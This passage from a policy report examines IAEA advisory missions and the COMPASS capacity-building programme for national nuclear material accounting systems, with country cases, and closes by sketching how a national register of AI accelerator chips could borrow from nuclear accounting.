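The team normally includes a safeguards inspector, who must come from a different section than the one responsible for the host country. The IAEA does not explain this rule in its guidelines, but two reasons are fairly clear. Officials may hesitate to tell their usual inspector that the inventory is incomplete, because she will be back in a few months to check their books. If they took her advice, she would also later be inspecting arrangements she had helped design. An inspector from another section avoids both problems, but has to learn the country's history from documents and colleagues.

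The separation is only partial. Relevant IAEA staff receive the mission report, and the training section works with the officer responsible for the country when it follows up on the action plan. The inspectorate may therefore hear about any gap an official admits to, so candour carries some risk for the host. Sharing this information seems right, because the IAEA could hardly help to fix an incomplete inventory while its own inspectors went on relying on it.

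### The missions so far

From 2004 to October 2021, the IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, with teams drawn from more than 50 people from the IAEA and 25 states. At about that time, 178 states had comprehensive agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Mutluer's December 2021 IAEA article, *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*. The service had therefore reached at most 13% of them in 17 years. Many of those states have well-established systems and little need for a visit, but 23 is still few compared with the dozens of countries that have the reporting problems described earlier.

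If the IAEA's total includes follow-up missions, the count also implies that at most one country had received a second visit. The 2005 guidelines provided for an action plan but did not mention follow-up missions. So for most of the service's history, teams almost never returned to check whether a country had fixed the problems found on the first visit.

In 2022, Bangladesh hosted the first mission to use the new self-assessment, according to Yamada's October 2022 IAEA article, *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*. The IAEA planned a mission for each state in the next phase of COMPASS.

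Host governments have said little publicly about what the teams found. Tajikistan is one of the more open examples. Ilhom Mirsaidzoda, who directs the country's nuclear regulator, told Mutluer that the mission had helped his agency better understand its safeguards duties and how to streamline verification with the IAEA. The country also received a national training course in June 2018 and hands-on training in the IAEA's reporting software, and it now runs courses for its neighbours. Mutluer's article does not list the team's recommendations or identify which ones Tajikistan carried out. It also describes the training as a separate form of assistance, so it is unclear whether the mission led to it.

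Officials sometimes discuss their experience at conferences. The programme of the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards* (2018) includes a roundtable on ISSAS missions and self-assessment. A speaker from Moldova was due to talk for five minutes about how the country had used ISSAS to strengthen its safeguards system, and an American speaker was due to talk for five minutes about a self-assessment tool for operators and regulators. Authorities can get practical advice from such talks, but the speakers decide which findings to mention, and few would choose the most embarrassing ones.

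### Confidential reports

The IAEA first sends a mission report only to the authorities concerned, the people who contributed to it and relevant IAEA staff. The host decides whether anyone else may see it. The rule was the same in 2005.

There is a good case for keeping the findings confidential. Otherwise, a government that volunteers for a review could see its weaknesses reported in the press, while a neighbour that never asked for one would keep its reputation. Officials would also write a less candid self-assessment if they expected the opposition or a rival ministry to read it. Some details are also sensitive for security reasons. A report might reveal that nobody has checked on a plutonium source for years, or that inspectors can't enter a particular warehouse, and a thief could use that information.

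Confidentiality also makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to judge whether the missions work, because they can't tell which gaps are most common, how many recommendations governments carry out or how long this takes. Comparing how punctually a country reports before and after a mission would give only weak evidence, because a government that asks for a review has already decided to take the subject seriously and might have improved without one. Other states also lose out, because they are meant to copy the good practices that teams identify.

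Other IAEA review services publish more. In April 2018 an IAEA team reviewed radiation safety education and training in Tajikistan, and the IAEA (2018) posted a summary on its website. In July 2025 a team of seven visited Zambia to review how it deals with lost or stolen nuclear and radioactive material. According to Zawya's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Mission to Zambia Finds Strong Commitment* (2025), the team recommended that Zambia develop comprehensive training programmes, including exercises, and identified good practices in information security and in reducing insider threats.

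How a country detects smuggled nuclear material is at least as sensitive as how it keeps its nuclear material accounts, so security alone can't justify withholding every finding from an ISSAS mission. But the Zambian example also shows how little a diplomatic summary may contain. Saying that training could be improved applies to almost any country and doesn't tell the reader how bad the existing training was.

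Publishing total counts would be more useful and would not embarrass any state. The IAEA's training section tracks every action plan and must notify the relevant directors when a state completes an action. It should therefore be able to publish, without naming countries, how many recommendations its teams made in each of the six areas and what share states had carried out. Because there are only a few missions a year, it would have to combine several years of data so that readers could not identify the hosts. The full reports could stay restricted.

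### Acting on the advice

Each report includes an action plan with targets and due dates that the state has agreed to. The IAEA recommends reviewing progress once a year, for instance when the authority's staff are in Vienna for other meetings, and can provide tailored assistance if the state asks. It has no firm policy on follow-up missions. One passage of its guidelines limits them to exceptional cases. According to another, they typically take place after two to four years, because a state needs about two years to make significant progress and a visit after more than four may have limited effect. A flow chart in the same document puts the follow-up stage at 12 to 18 months. A state could write an inspection procedure in that time, but many parliaments would need longer to amend a law.

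Nobody can compel the state to carry out the plan. The IAEA can send reminders, offer training and look for donors, but it can't amend the host's radiation law or add a post to its civil service. Often the authority can't make these changes either. *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, from the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network (APSN), a group of organisations that work on safeguards in the region, says the mission's report helps the IAEA understand clearly why the state is struggling and gives the authority an IAEA-backed document to use as leverage with national decision makers. For example, an accounting officer who has asked for a second post every year can show the finance ministry a recommendation from an international team.

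This works best where the obstacle is an inattentive ministry. It works less well where the government has no money, and it does not help where the government prefers a weak authority or nobody sends the request. A state with no responsive safeguards contact would have to find someone to answer the IAEA's letters before it could host a preparatory meeting, translate its laws and write a twenty-page account of its shortcomings.

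## The COMPASS pilot in seven states, 2020-2023

An ISSAS mission leaves the host with an action plan, but the authority still has to find a lawyer to draft the missing regulation, someone to train its staff and money for equipment. The IAEA's ordinary courses help with only part of this. According to Yamada, they reached just over 200 people from 50 states in 2021, or about four per state. An officer who returns from a two-week course may know what is wrong with her country's regulations but have no way to change them.

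The IAEA launched COMPASS in September 2020 to do this follow-up work with a few governments at a time. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* says the agency did so because many states needed longer and more tailored help than its training programmes offered. COMPASS combines legal advice, training, equipment and computer support in one package for each country. The IAEA planned to run it for five years, the first two as a pilot, and to fund it mainly with voluntary contributions.

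COMPASS absorbed the 2019 initiative for states whose first reports were missing, but its pilot covered a wider group. At the launch the IAEA named Guatemala, Malaysia, Rwanda, Türkiye and Uzbekistan, and by mid-2021 Jordan and Saudi Arabia had joined. Three of the seven had small quantities protocols, and one of those three, Guatemala, had no nuclear facility. It is not public whether any of the seven was among the 19 states in the earlier initiative.

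### From needs to a workplan

The IAEA chose the participants from governments that had expressed interest. Its staff then worked with officials designated by each government to decide where help would do the most good. This did not require a full ISSAS mission. Because of the pandemic, the IAEA carried out no such missions between July 2020 and June 2021.

This saved time, but it gave the officials receiving the help a large say in deciding what was wrong. In the imaginary small state, an authority unaware of three of the twelve radiography cameras might have asked for better reporting software rather than help finding them. For the round after the pilot, the IAEA made an ISSAS mission the normal first step.

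The two sides then agreed on a workplan, which set out the activities, a timeline and the expected outcomes. For example, a partner country's lawyer might help draft a rule on entering private warehouses, with the expected outcome that the minister signs it by December. In the round that began in 2024, each workplan also has performance indicators, and IAEA staff check progress against them every quarter. The IAEA monitored progress in the pilot too, but its public accounts of the pilot mention only expected outcomes, not performance indicators.

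An indicator's usefulness depends heavily on what it measures. An authority can meet the indicator "three officers trained" and still report late. "All twelve cameras in the June inventory" is harder to achieve and is much better evidence of the state of the accounts.

The IAEA then matched each state's needs with what other governments could offer. Fifteen member states were supporting the pilot in 2022, according to *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)*, a paper by IAEA officials (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2022). The Czech nuclear regulator provided four webinars, three technical visits to the Czech Republic and an expert's visit to one pilot state, its non-proliferation director said in the IAEA's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting for and Control*. Britain's regulator mentored an unnamed pilot state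 that was writing a national safeguards training plan, and Britain also gave money, according to *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, from the UK's national nuclear laboratory (UKNNL).

A visiting regulator can bring things an IAEA lecturer may not have, such as the form her own inspectors fill in and some experience of persuading a finance ministry. But her advice may need simplifying, because the procedures of an office that supervises power reactors would be too much work for two people looking after radiography cameras.

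Much of the early work took place online because of the pandemic. Uzbekistan started first, in October 2020, according to UzDaily's *IAEA notes the successful cooperation with Uzbekistan* (2023), but the IAEA dates the start of work under the workplans to early 2021. The October date may refer to the planning stage.

### What the seven states received

The pilot ended in March 2023, a few months later than planned. The IAEA's *COMPASS*, a summary of the finished pilot, reports 96 activities, or about 14 per country. That number is hard to interpret because activities vary in size. Of the 16 activities the IAEA itemised for the first year of the next round, half were kick-off events and bilateral meetings.

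Between mid-2021 and mid-2022, the IAEA held two webinars and several training events for national decision-makers, and bought laptops and radionuclide identification devices for pilot states. Each state wrote guidelines and procedures for its safeguards work, and experts from partner countries reviewed them. Six of the seven states received training on the legal basis of safeguards and help reviewing their laws and regulations. The first professional seminar for participating states, in November 2022, included a tour of Zwentendorf, an Austrian nuclear power plant that never operated and is now used partly for training.

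A radionuclide identification device is a hand-held detector that measures the energies of gamma rays. Different radioactive substances emit gamma rays at different energies, so an official can use it to check whether a heavy grey block in a hospital store is lead or depleted uranium. The official still needs the supplier's papers or a scale to know how many kilograms to report.

It is much harder to tell which state received what.

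| State | Relevant circumstances | Help or need described for that state |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | No nuclear facility; revised small quantities protocol | Training with a hand-held gamma-ray detector |
| Jordan | No details given | No details given |
| Malaysia | Licensing law dating from 1984 | Regulations, guidelines, licence conditions and staff training |
| Rwanda | Considering nuclear power | No details given |
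| Saudi Arabia | Later gave money to the next round | No details given |
| Türkiye | First nuclear power plant project | Need for training at the plant and at the regulator |
| Uzbekistan | IAEA review of its nuclear power plans in 2020–21 | Secure exchange of data, according to its ambassador |

For Jordan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, the IAEA describes only the help it gave to the group as a whole. One of the three may be the state that Britain mentored, or the one that did not receive the legal training.

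Hatem Karakurt of Türkiye's nuclear regulator told the IAEA that the country's power plant project required training plant staff in nuclear material accountancy and the regulator's staff in how to control the material. The plant has to record each serial-numbered fuel assembly as it moves from the fresh-fuel store to the reactor and then to the spent-fuel pool. The regulator has to be able to check those records before sending them to the IAEA, and without trained staff it can do little more than forward them.

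According to the IAEA, a state especially needs a robust accounting system when it plans or builds a nuclear facility, accepts the revised small quantities protocol or brings an additional protocol into force, because each step creates new reporting duties. Türkiye fits that description well, and Rwanda and Uzbekistan fit it to some extent. A training programme may therefore achieve more in these countries than elsewhere, though their governments also had the strongest reasons to improve without one.

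### Malaysia's regulations, guidelines and licence conditions

Malaysia is the only pilot state for which an official has publicly listed the main areas of work. Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an assistant director at the Department of Atomic Energy, called COMPASS "a game changer". She said that in two years it had helped her department review its regulations, develop technical guidelines and licence conditions, improve training within the authority, and identify gaps in how it implemented safeguards, though she did not say what the gaps were.

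Malaysia signed its safeguards agreement in February 1972 and an additional protocol in November 2005, according to an undated presentation by the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Board. Its main nuclear statute, the *Atomic Energy Licensing Act 1984*, set up the board and has sections on licence conditions, registers and returns, including a return for every sale of radioactive material. The board could therefore already collect a good deal of information. Whether its registers covered uranium shielding as well as radioactive sources is not public.

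Malaysia amended the Act in 2025. The science ministry said in a statement carried by Newswav's *Mosti* that the amendment widened regulation to cover safety, security and safeguards. *Beyond Nuclear Power*, a comparison of the old and new rules by the Malaysian law firm HHQ, lists nuclear material accounting, 24-hour reporting and access for IAEA inspectors among the additions. If that comparison is right, the officials who took part in COMPASS were working under a law with few or no explicit provisions on accounting for nuclear material. This was probably one of their gaps, and a two-year programme could not be sure of closing it because only parliament could amend the Act.

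In the meantime, they could use three weaker instruments. A regulation binds everyone it covers but cannot exceed the powers that the parent law grants. A technical guideline explains how to comply, for example which form to use or how to estimate the weight of shielding that cannot be removed, but it is usually not binding. A licence condition binds one licence holder, and an authority can normally add it when issuing or renewing the licence.

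Of the three, the licence condition is probably the quickest way to get better figures. Suppose an authority requires every licensed radiography firm to list its depleted uranium by serial number and weight each June, and to report any sale or transfer within ten days. A firm that ignores the condition risks its licence. But the condition doesn't cover a scrap dealer who buys an old camera and has no licence, or a university that never applied for one. To reach them, the authority needs a general legal duty and the power to enter their premises.

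Aliasrudin said that COMPASS helped her department review its regulations, but a review can end without any change. She said it also helped "develop" guidelines and licence conditions. That word suggests new texts, but it doesn't show how many licence holders they now apply to.

The change to training is also hard to measure, because neither she nor the IAEA said how many officers took part or what they could do afterwards. She described it as training within the authority, which the department could repeat for new staff. Malaysia also had a participant in a separate IAEA scheme, a traineeship for young professionals that ended in November 2021.

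COMPASS may have made Malaysia's 2025 amendment easier to draft, but there is no public evidence of how much it helped. The programme reviewed safeguards rules with Malaysian officials, and the amendment, which includes nuclear accounting, followed two years after the programme ended. Neither the ministry's statement nor the IAEA's accounts link the two, and the government had other reasons to act. The ministry described the amendment as preparation for joining international agreements. Malaysia was also considering nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Malaysia tightens nuclear law*.

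The ministry said it would enforce the amended Act in stages, and that the provisions on permits, financial guarantees, a radioactive waste fund and some fines would have to wait for new regulations.

### Guatemala and Rwanda

Guatemala has no nuclear facilities and no stocks of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, so its accounts probably resemble the earlier list of cameras, shielding and laboratory bottles more than the accounts of a fuel plant.

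The only help that the IAEA describes for Guatemala is a COMPASS training session where participants learned to use a hand-held gamma-ray detector. This suits such a country, because an official who takes a detector into a hospital basement may find uranium shielding that no licence file mentions. Detectors can help to find holders who don't know that they have anything to report. Malaysia's authority worked on rules that require holders to report what they have. Both countries need reporting rules and detectors, and officials need the right to enter a hospital before they can use a detector there.

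The work of running an accounting system does not shrink in proportion to the amount of nuclear material. A country with a dozen cameras still needs a correct list of them, a legal duty to report, an official who answers the IAEA's letters and someone to take over when that official leaves. Its authority also has fewer people to do all this than a larger state's. This is a reason to give Guatemala one of the seven places in a programme that depends on donations, even though it has very little uranium.

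Rwanda's needs are changing because the government wants to build a small reactor. In 2026 an IAEA review of the country's readiness for nuclear power recommended that it finish reviewing its existing legislation, according to The African Mirror's *Rwanda passes IAEA nuclear infrastructure review as Kigali eyes first SMR*. Rwanda was therefore still working on its nuclear law three years after the pilot ended. This does not show that COMPASS failed there, because safeguards are only one of 19 subjects in such a review and the unfinished legislation may concern liability or reactor safety.

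### Did the accounts improve?

The IAEA reports that the pilot led to new laws, regulations "and/or" procedures across the seven states and increased their technical capabilities. This description would be accurate whether all seven had passed a nuclear safeguards law or one had passed a law and the other six had written internal instructions. The IAEA does not publish a list of what each state adopted.

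There is little reason to doubt that the states received the help, since Czech and British accounts confirm parts of it and Malaysia's official named specific kinds of work. But none of these accounts shows that any of the seven states now reports to the IAEA more punctually or accurately. They give no figures for late reports before and after the pilot, for corrections, or for shipments that failed to match another country's records. UzDaily gives no figures either, but reports that Uzbekistan's ambassador credited COMPASS with greater transparency and a secure exchange of data in a speech at the ceremony where he received his country's certificate.

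Most of the praise for COMPASS comes from officials thanking the IAEA for training and equipment, and from the IAEA itself, which was asking donors to pay for the next round. Both had reason to be generous. They may well be right about the benefits, but a new procedure or laptop is only a step towards a correct ledger. For example, an authority can write an excellent inspection manual but have no staff free to carry out the inspections.

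The IAEA could test the claim with data it already has. Every accounting report has a due date and an arrival date, so the IAEA could compare the share of reports that the seven states sent on time in the three years before COMPASS and in the three years after it. It could also compare discrepancies between the states' reports and its own findings over the same periods. It would need to publish only one combined figure for all seven states.

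Such a comparison would need careful interpretation. Türkiye would have had to train accountants for its power plant with or without COMPASS, so some improvement there would be weak evidence that the programme worked. An authority that starts checking its inventory more thoroughly may also appear to get worse at first. If the imaginary state found its three missing cameras, it would have to correct its inventory by 45 kg of depleted uranium, and its record for that year would look less accurate than before the check. A useful evaluation would therefore have to follow the states for several years and separate newly discovered material from ordinary bookkeeping errors. The IAEA has said it plans a long-term evaluation of the programme's effect on national systems as part of the round that began in 2024.

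## COMPASS in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, 2024-2026

For the next round of COMPASS, the IAEA chose four states whose nuclear accounts had little in common. Bangladesh was building a nuclear power plant, Ghana had a small research reactor and wanted nuclear power, Bolivia was building its first research reactor, and Cameroon had no reactor. The IAEA announced the choice on 27 December 2023, and work began in January 2024.

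| State | Facilities and plans | Advisory mission | Activities in 2024 besides kick-offs and bilateral meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Power plant at Rooppur | 2022 | 5 |
| Ghana | Research reactor; plans for nuclear power | June 2024 | 3 |
| Cameroon | Locations outside facilities only | July 2024 | None listed |
| Bolivia | Research reactor project | March 2025 | None listed |

The last column comes from sorting the activities in the IAEA's *Progress brief* by country. Almost all of the first year's practical help went to the two states that already had a reactor.

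### What each state has to account for

Bangladesh has the largest task. Its safeguards agreement dates from June 1982, according to the IAEA, and it has run a research reactor near Dhaka since the 1980s, so it already has experience accounting for fuel. But the two Russian-designed reactors at Rooppur will multiply the amount of material it must account for. If each fuel assembly holds 470 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, it contains about 21 kg of uranium-235, and four assemblies hold more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 75 kg. By comparison, the 15 kg of depleted uranium in a radiography camera is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. The Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA) must be able to detect an error of a few assemblies among hundreds.

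Ghana's Chinese-designed reactor has a thermal power of 30 kilowatts, according to Creamer Media's *IAEA experts commend Ghana for its commitment to nuclear safety* (2024). Each Rooppur reactor will produce roughly 100,000 times as much heat. Because Ghana's reactor is so small, its fuel stays in place for years and the accounting records rarely change. Even so, Ghana must send the IAEA the full set of accounting reports because it gave up its small quantities protocol in 2012, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The Nuclear Regulatory Authority handles Ghana's safeguards work, and its director general, Nii Kwashie Allotey, welcomed the country's selection for COMPASS.

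A power plant would change that workload. The IAEA divides a new country's path to nuclear power into three phases. The second, which comes before construction, includes aligning national law with international non-proliferation rules. The American Nuclear Society's *Ghana takes another step in nuclear partnership with U.S., China* describes these phases and reports that IAEA experts have visited Ghana to look at its preferred sites. Ghana therefore had reason to revise its safeguards law whether or not it joined COMPASS.

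Bolivia is building a small research reactor at El Alto with the Russian state company Rosatom, and its electricity regulator also oversees nuclear technology. Its additional protocol entered into force, apparently in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2024 Bolivia gave up the original text of its small quantities protocol. It could not adopt the revised text because of the reactor project, so it has to prepare for full reporting. Officials who had been required to report very little to the IAEA had to learn quickly how to declare an inventory, a reactor design and a list of nuclear-related activities.

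Of the four countries, Cameroon is closest to the imaginary small state with twelve radiography cameras. It has had a safeguards agreement since December 2004, also has an additional protocol and the revised small quantities protocol, and has no stocks of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Nzouatcha's *Strengthening the Regulatory Framework for Safety and Security for Transport* recounts that the country set up a radiation protection agency in 2002 and later turned it into an authority for radiological safety and nuclear security. An authority with that history may know the country's radioactive sources well but its uranium shielding less well, because the shielding poses little radiation risk. The IAEA's advisory team visited a location outside facilities in Douala, the country's main port, in July 2024.

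### The timetable

The IAEA set aside January to July 2024 for assessing each state's needs through an advisory mission, and July to August for writing the workplans. In August, it began carrying out the workplans and looking for up to three partner governments for each state.

Bangladesh fitted this schedule best because its mission took place in 2022 and its priorities were already known. Ghana's mission was in June 2024, which left some time to use its findings. Cameroon's followed in July, so its officials probably had to write their plan from the exit presentation or an early draft of the report.

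Bolivia hosted its mission in March 2025, about seven months after the period set aside for writing the plans. Yet the IAEA reports that national officials approved the states' completed workplans in the first year. Bolivia's plan may have been based on an earlier and less thorough assessment, or it may have been delayed in a way the IAEA's general statement doesn't show. Either way, Bolivia received the experts' advice with less than two years left in the round.

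### What the IAEA delivered in 2024

The IAEA counted 16 activities in 2024. Eight were kick-off events and bilateral meetings across the four states. The other eight were:

- for Bangladesh, a course on nuclear material accounting for BAERA's staff, a mock inspection at Rooppur, a workshop to review safeguards regulations, a webinar on management systems, and a meeting on the state of its accounting procedures;
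- for Ghana, two online consultations on writing procedures, and a briefing by the IAEA's lawyers for a review of its nuclear law and safeguards regulations.

The advisory missions to Ghana and Cameroon are not on this list, so Cameroon received more attention than the zero in the table suggests.

The IAEA's brief does not describe the mock inspection's scenario or findings, but participants probably practised the tasks involved in a real inspection at a power plant. In a real inspection, inspectors check the plant's records and a selection of its fuel assemblies. Plant staff have to find the right records, get the visitors through security and radiation checks, and explain any difference between the ledger and what is in the store. National officials have to do the same checks in their own inspections and accompany the IAEA's inspectors on theirs.

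Suppose the ledger lists assembly 0147 in the store's third row, but the inspector finds assembly 0174 there. The count is still correct and no uranium is missing, but someone has swapped two digits, perhaps in a report already sent to Vienna. In a rehearsal, the operator can correct the entry and change the form so that a second person reads each number back. In a real inspection, the IAEA may have to open an inquiry. Rehearsing is also easier before the reactors run, because fresh fuel is only mildly radioactive and people can walk up to it, whereas fuel that has spent a few years in the core sits under several metres of water.

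A rehearsal is a limited test because the plant knows the date, has time to tidy its records, and will probably have its best accountant on duty. The rehearsal can show that the procedure works when the plant is prepared, but BAERA would learn more about ordinary days from an unannounced visit of its own.

Bangladesh reviewed its safeguards regulations with the IAEA, while Ghana's review also covered its nuclear law. Gaps in Bangladesh's regulations may have been quicker to fix than gaps in Ghana's law, which only parliament could change. Ghana was writing inspection and accounting procedures at the same time. That is sensible if the law already gives its officials the powers they need. Otherwise, some of the procedures may have to change later.

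Creamer Media reported in December 2024 that three IAEA staff and 14 experts from 13 countries had reviewed Ghana's rules on nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety, about six months after the safeguards mission. Both reviews needed documents, interviews and probably some of the same officials, so staff time may have limited how much help Ghana could use.

### 2025 and 2026

In its August 2025 report to member states, the IAEA counted 20 activities from July 2024 to June 2025. They included two joint reviews of safeguards regulations, two national training courses and the mock inspection. This figure can't be added to the earlier 16 because both counts include the second half of 2024.

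The two counts allow a rough estimate of 20 to 28 activities in the first 18 months, or five to seven per country, including the kick-off events. This assumes that the eight practical activities of 2024 all took place after August, when work under the plans began. Between 8 and 16 of that year's activities would then fall within both periods, and the IAEA would have delivered between 4 and 12 more in the first half of 2025. The pilot averaged about 14 per country over two and a half years, a slightly faster pace, although the IAEA may not have counted activities in the same way.

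One of the two joint reviews was presumably Ghana's, since the lawyers had only held a briefing for it by the end of 2024. Participants also did a training exercise at a nuclear research centre in Řež, Czech Republic. Such a visit may be the only chance for the countries without a reactor to practise on material they do not have at home.

The IAEA had set aside the second year for carrying out the workplans, and the count to June 2025 covers only half of that year. Bolivia and Cameroon may therefore have received their most useful help later. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, listed the completion of this first regular cycle among the achievements of the past four years. The IAEA had promised a final report at the end of the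 cycle, but Xinhua's account of the speech gives no findings from one and does not name the states that will come next.

### Who pays and who helps

COMPASS has been part of the IAEA's regular offer to member states since 2024, but the agency's regular budget does not fund it. By the time of the IAEA's brief, nine governments had given money for the round: Australia, Belgium, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The brief does not include the amount each gave or the cost of helping one country.

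A larger group of partners provides expertise, for example by hosting visits, teaching courses or reviewing draft regulations. The IAEA's brief names 18 member states and the European Commission, 19 partners in all. The IAEA's August 2025 report lists the same partners except Saudi Arabia, for a total of 18. Saudi Arabia contributed money, so the report may list only partners that supply expertise, but the IAEA does not explain the difference.

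Saudi Arabia, which received help in the pilot, gave up its small quantities protocol between July 2024 and June 2025, so it must now send the IAEA full accounting reports. This is a firmer sign of change than a count of training events, though Saudi Arabia's nuclear plans would eventually have required it.

Each of the four countries can have up to three partners, which makes twelve pairings at most, and more than twelve partners are willing to help. A shortage of foreign experts is therefore probably not why only four countries take part. Finding suitable experts is harder. Many of the partners regulate large power reactors, which is useful to Bangladesh but much less so to Cameroon. Singapore, which has no reactors, may have more relevant advice about tracking material in hospitals and workshops. Language also matters. A Bolivian official can work directly with Argentina or Spain but may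 need an interpreter with Finland.

Money is a more likely constraint. A three-year workplan depends on donors who may change their priorities after the first year, and the IAEA was asking for more funds while the round was under way. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the safeguards department's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements rely increasingly on voluntary contributions. The department wants some donors to commit to steady funding for particular areas, such as training, and is considering a fund that could also accept money or services from private companies. Steady funding would especially help a programme that promises several years of support at the start.

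### Four states at a time

According to the IAEA, 182 states must maintain a national accounting system. The four in this round are about 2% of them. Including the seven in the pilot, COMPASS has reached 11, or 6%.

Most of the 182 states do not need a programme like COMPASS. In 2019, about a quarter of the 175 states then under comprehensive safeguards, or roughly 44, had gaps in their nuclear law, and they are a better basis for comparison. At four states every three years, the IAEA would need 33 years to put each of them through COMPASS once. Some will improve without it, and others will need help again after losing trained staff.

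Ordinary training reaches far more countries than COMPASS. From July 2024 to June 2025, the IAEA trained more than 358 people from 147 states, or about 2.4 per state. COMPASS gives more intensive help, which takes IAEA staff time as well as money. Each participating country has its own COMPASS officer, supported by training assistants, and the programme also uses inspectors, data specialists and lawyers who have other work.

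The IAEA could help more states by offering some of them a smaller version of COMPASS. Cameroon, for example, does not need a mock inspection at a power plant. Several countries whose only nuclear material is in radiography cameras, shielding and laboratory bottles could share a course, a model procedure and a visiting lawyer, though officials would still have to search each country's hospitals and workshops separately. It is uncertain whether a cheaper version would work as well, because the IAEA has not published the cost or results of the full one.

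### Checking whether the accounts got better

The COMPASS team summarises its quarterly progress checks for the director of the division that runs the programme. These checks are ordinary project management and should quickly show if a workshop is late or a ministry has stopped answering letters. They are less suited to judging whether the programme was worth the money, because the same division helps to diagnose a state's problems, organises the help and assesses progress. The IAEA also treats the quarterly results as internal.

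The IAEA also plans a long-term evaluation, and it seems to recognise that it needs better ways to measure progress. In January 2026 it listed about 80 abilities that its safeguards department wanted to build or improve with outside support, and marked 17 as top priorities. One of these was to strengthen national accounting systems and authorities "and monitor and measure progress". The department also argues that tracking how far an ability has developed is more meaningful than tracking only whether donors have met a request, so counting workshops would not meet its standard.

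The IAEA has already modernised a questionnaire that helps it assess how well national systems perform and where they need help. By June 2025, 127 states had joined its secure online portal for safeguards reports. The portal keeps a log that could supply the data for a before-and-after comparison.

The four countries would need different tests. In Bangladesh, the better test would be whether the first reports on the Rooppur plant's fuel are prompt and match the supplier's shipments. Comparing punctuality before and after COMPASS would be misleading, because the plant changes how many reports are due and how hard they are to prepare. For Ghana, an evaluator could ask whether the government has adopted the legal changes and whether inspectors use the new procedures. Bolivia's first test is whether its reactor design information and additional-protocol declarations reach the IAEA complete and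 on time.

In Cameroon, a good early measure would be the number of previously unlisted holders that officials find. A later one would be how many of those holders the inventory still lists correctly after two or three years. Cameroon may also offer the clearest evidence of COMPASS's effect, because it is the only one of the four countries with no reactor project that could explain an improvement.

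## A national register of AI accelerators

AI accelerators are chips designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Like radiography cameras, they have serial numbers, so a state could account for them by counting. Suppose the imaginary small state with twelve cameras also has 20,000 accelerators roughly comparable to the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A foreign company owns a data centre with 17,000 of them. The other 3,000 are in two local data centres, one run by a telephone company and one by a university.

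This is a modest stock. A data centre uses about 1 megawatt for every 1,000 H100s, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so the three sites would use about 20 megawatts. By comparison, Malaysia's data centres, which also do much ordinary computing, have a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts. Published proposals mostly describe chip registers in outline, so much of the detail below is inferred from nuclear accounting rules.

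### What goes into the register

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested that governments could require producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers of advanced AI chips, and that manufacturers could put a physical identifier on each chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that these companies are sophisticated enough to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would instead have owners register their chips and update the entry after each sale, which it judges feasible in less than a year. A state needs reports from both suppliers and owners, because owners' reports cover only one side of each sale.

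In the imagined state, each entry would describe one accelerator module, the board that a technician can pull out of a server and replace. It would give:

- the serial number, model and peak performance;
- the site, and the serial number of the server that holds the module;
- the owner, the operator and the owner's ultimate parent company;
- the supplier, the date of arrival and the number of any export licence;
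- the status, such as running, spare, in repair or scrapped.

The parent company matters because American export rules depend on it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the office that receives them is in another country. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

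Each data centre would be one accounting area, like a material balance area in a nuclear plant. The operator would report accelerators that enter or leave the site, but not those moved between racks.

| Event | What the holder reports | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | Every accelerator on site, including spares | Server makers and distributors |
| Import | Serial numbers and supplier | Customs; the exporter |
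| Sale or move to another site | Serial numbers and new location | The other party |
| Repair | Old and new serial numbers | The manufacturer |
| Scrapping | Serial numbers, with proof of destruction | The recycler |
| Export | Serial numbers and destination, before departure | Customs; the receiving country |

The register also needs a lower limit, or it would cover every student with a powerful workstation. A limit of 100 accelerators per owner would exclude such students, but a smuggler could evade it by splitting accelerators among several companies that each own 99. Importers should therefore report every accelerator of this class, however few they bring in, but small owners could skip the yearly stocktake.

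### The opening inventory and the first year

On the chosen date, the three operators list everything they hold. The authority can't tell from these lists whether a fourth data centre exists or whether an operator has left out a storeroom, so it also needs records from the supply side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip manufacturers, distributors and server makers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds factory output, customs papers and purchase data from large users. If suppliers report delivering 20,300 accelerators and the operators list 20,000, officials need to look for the other 300.

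Chips are easier than uranium to account for through their suppliers. When Egypt left imported uranium out of its first inventory, the IAEA had no short list of suppliers it could ask about every kilogram. By contrast, fewer than two dozen plants were making chips on advanced production lines in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy.

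Suppose that 3% of the state's accelerators fail during the first year (an assumed rate). That makes 600. The operators send 450 back to the manufacturer, give 150 to a recycler and import 600 replacements. The balance works as it does for uranium:

20,000 + 600 − (450 + 150) = 20,000.

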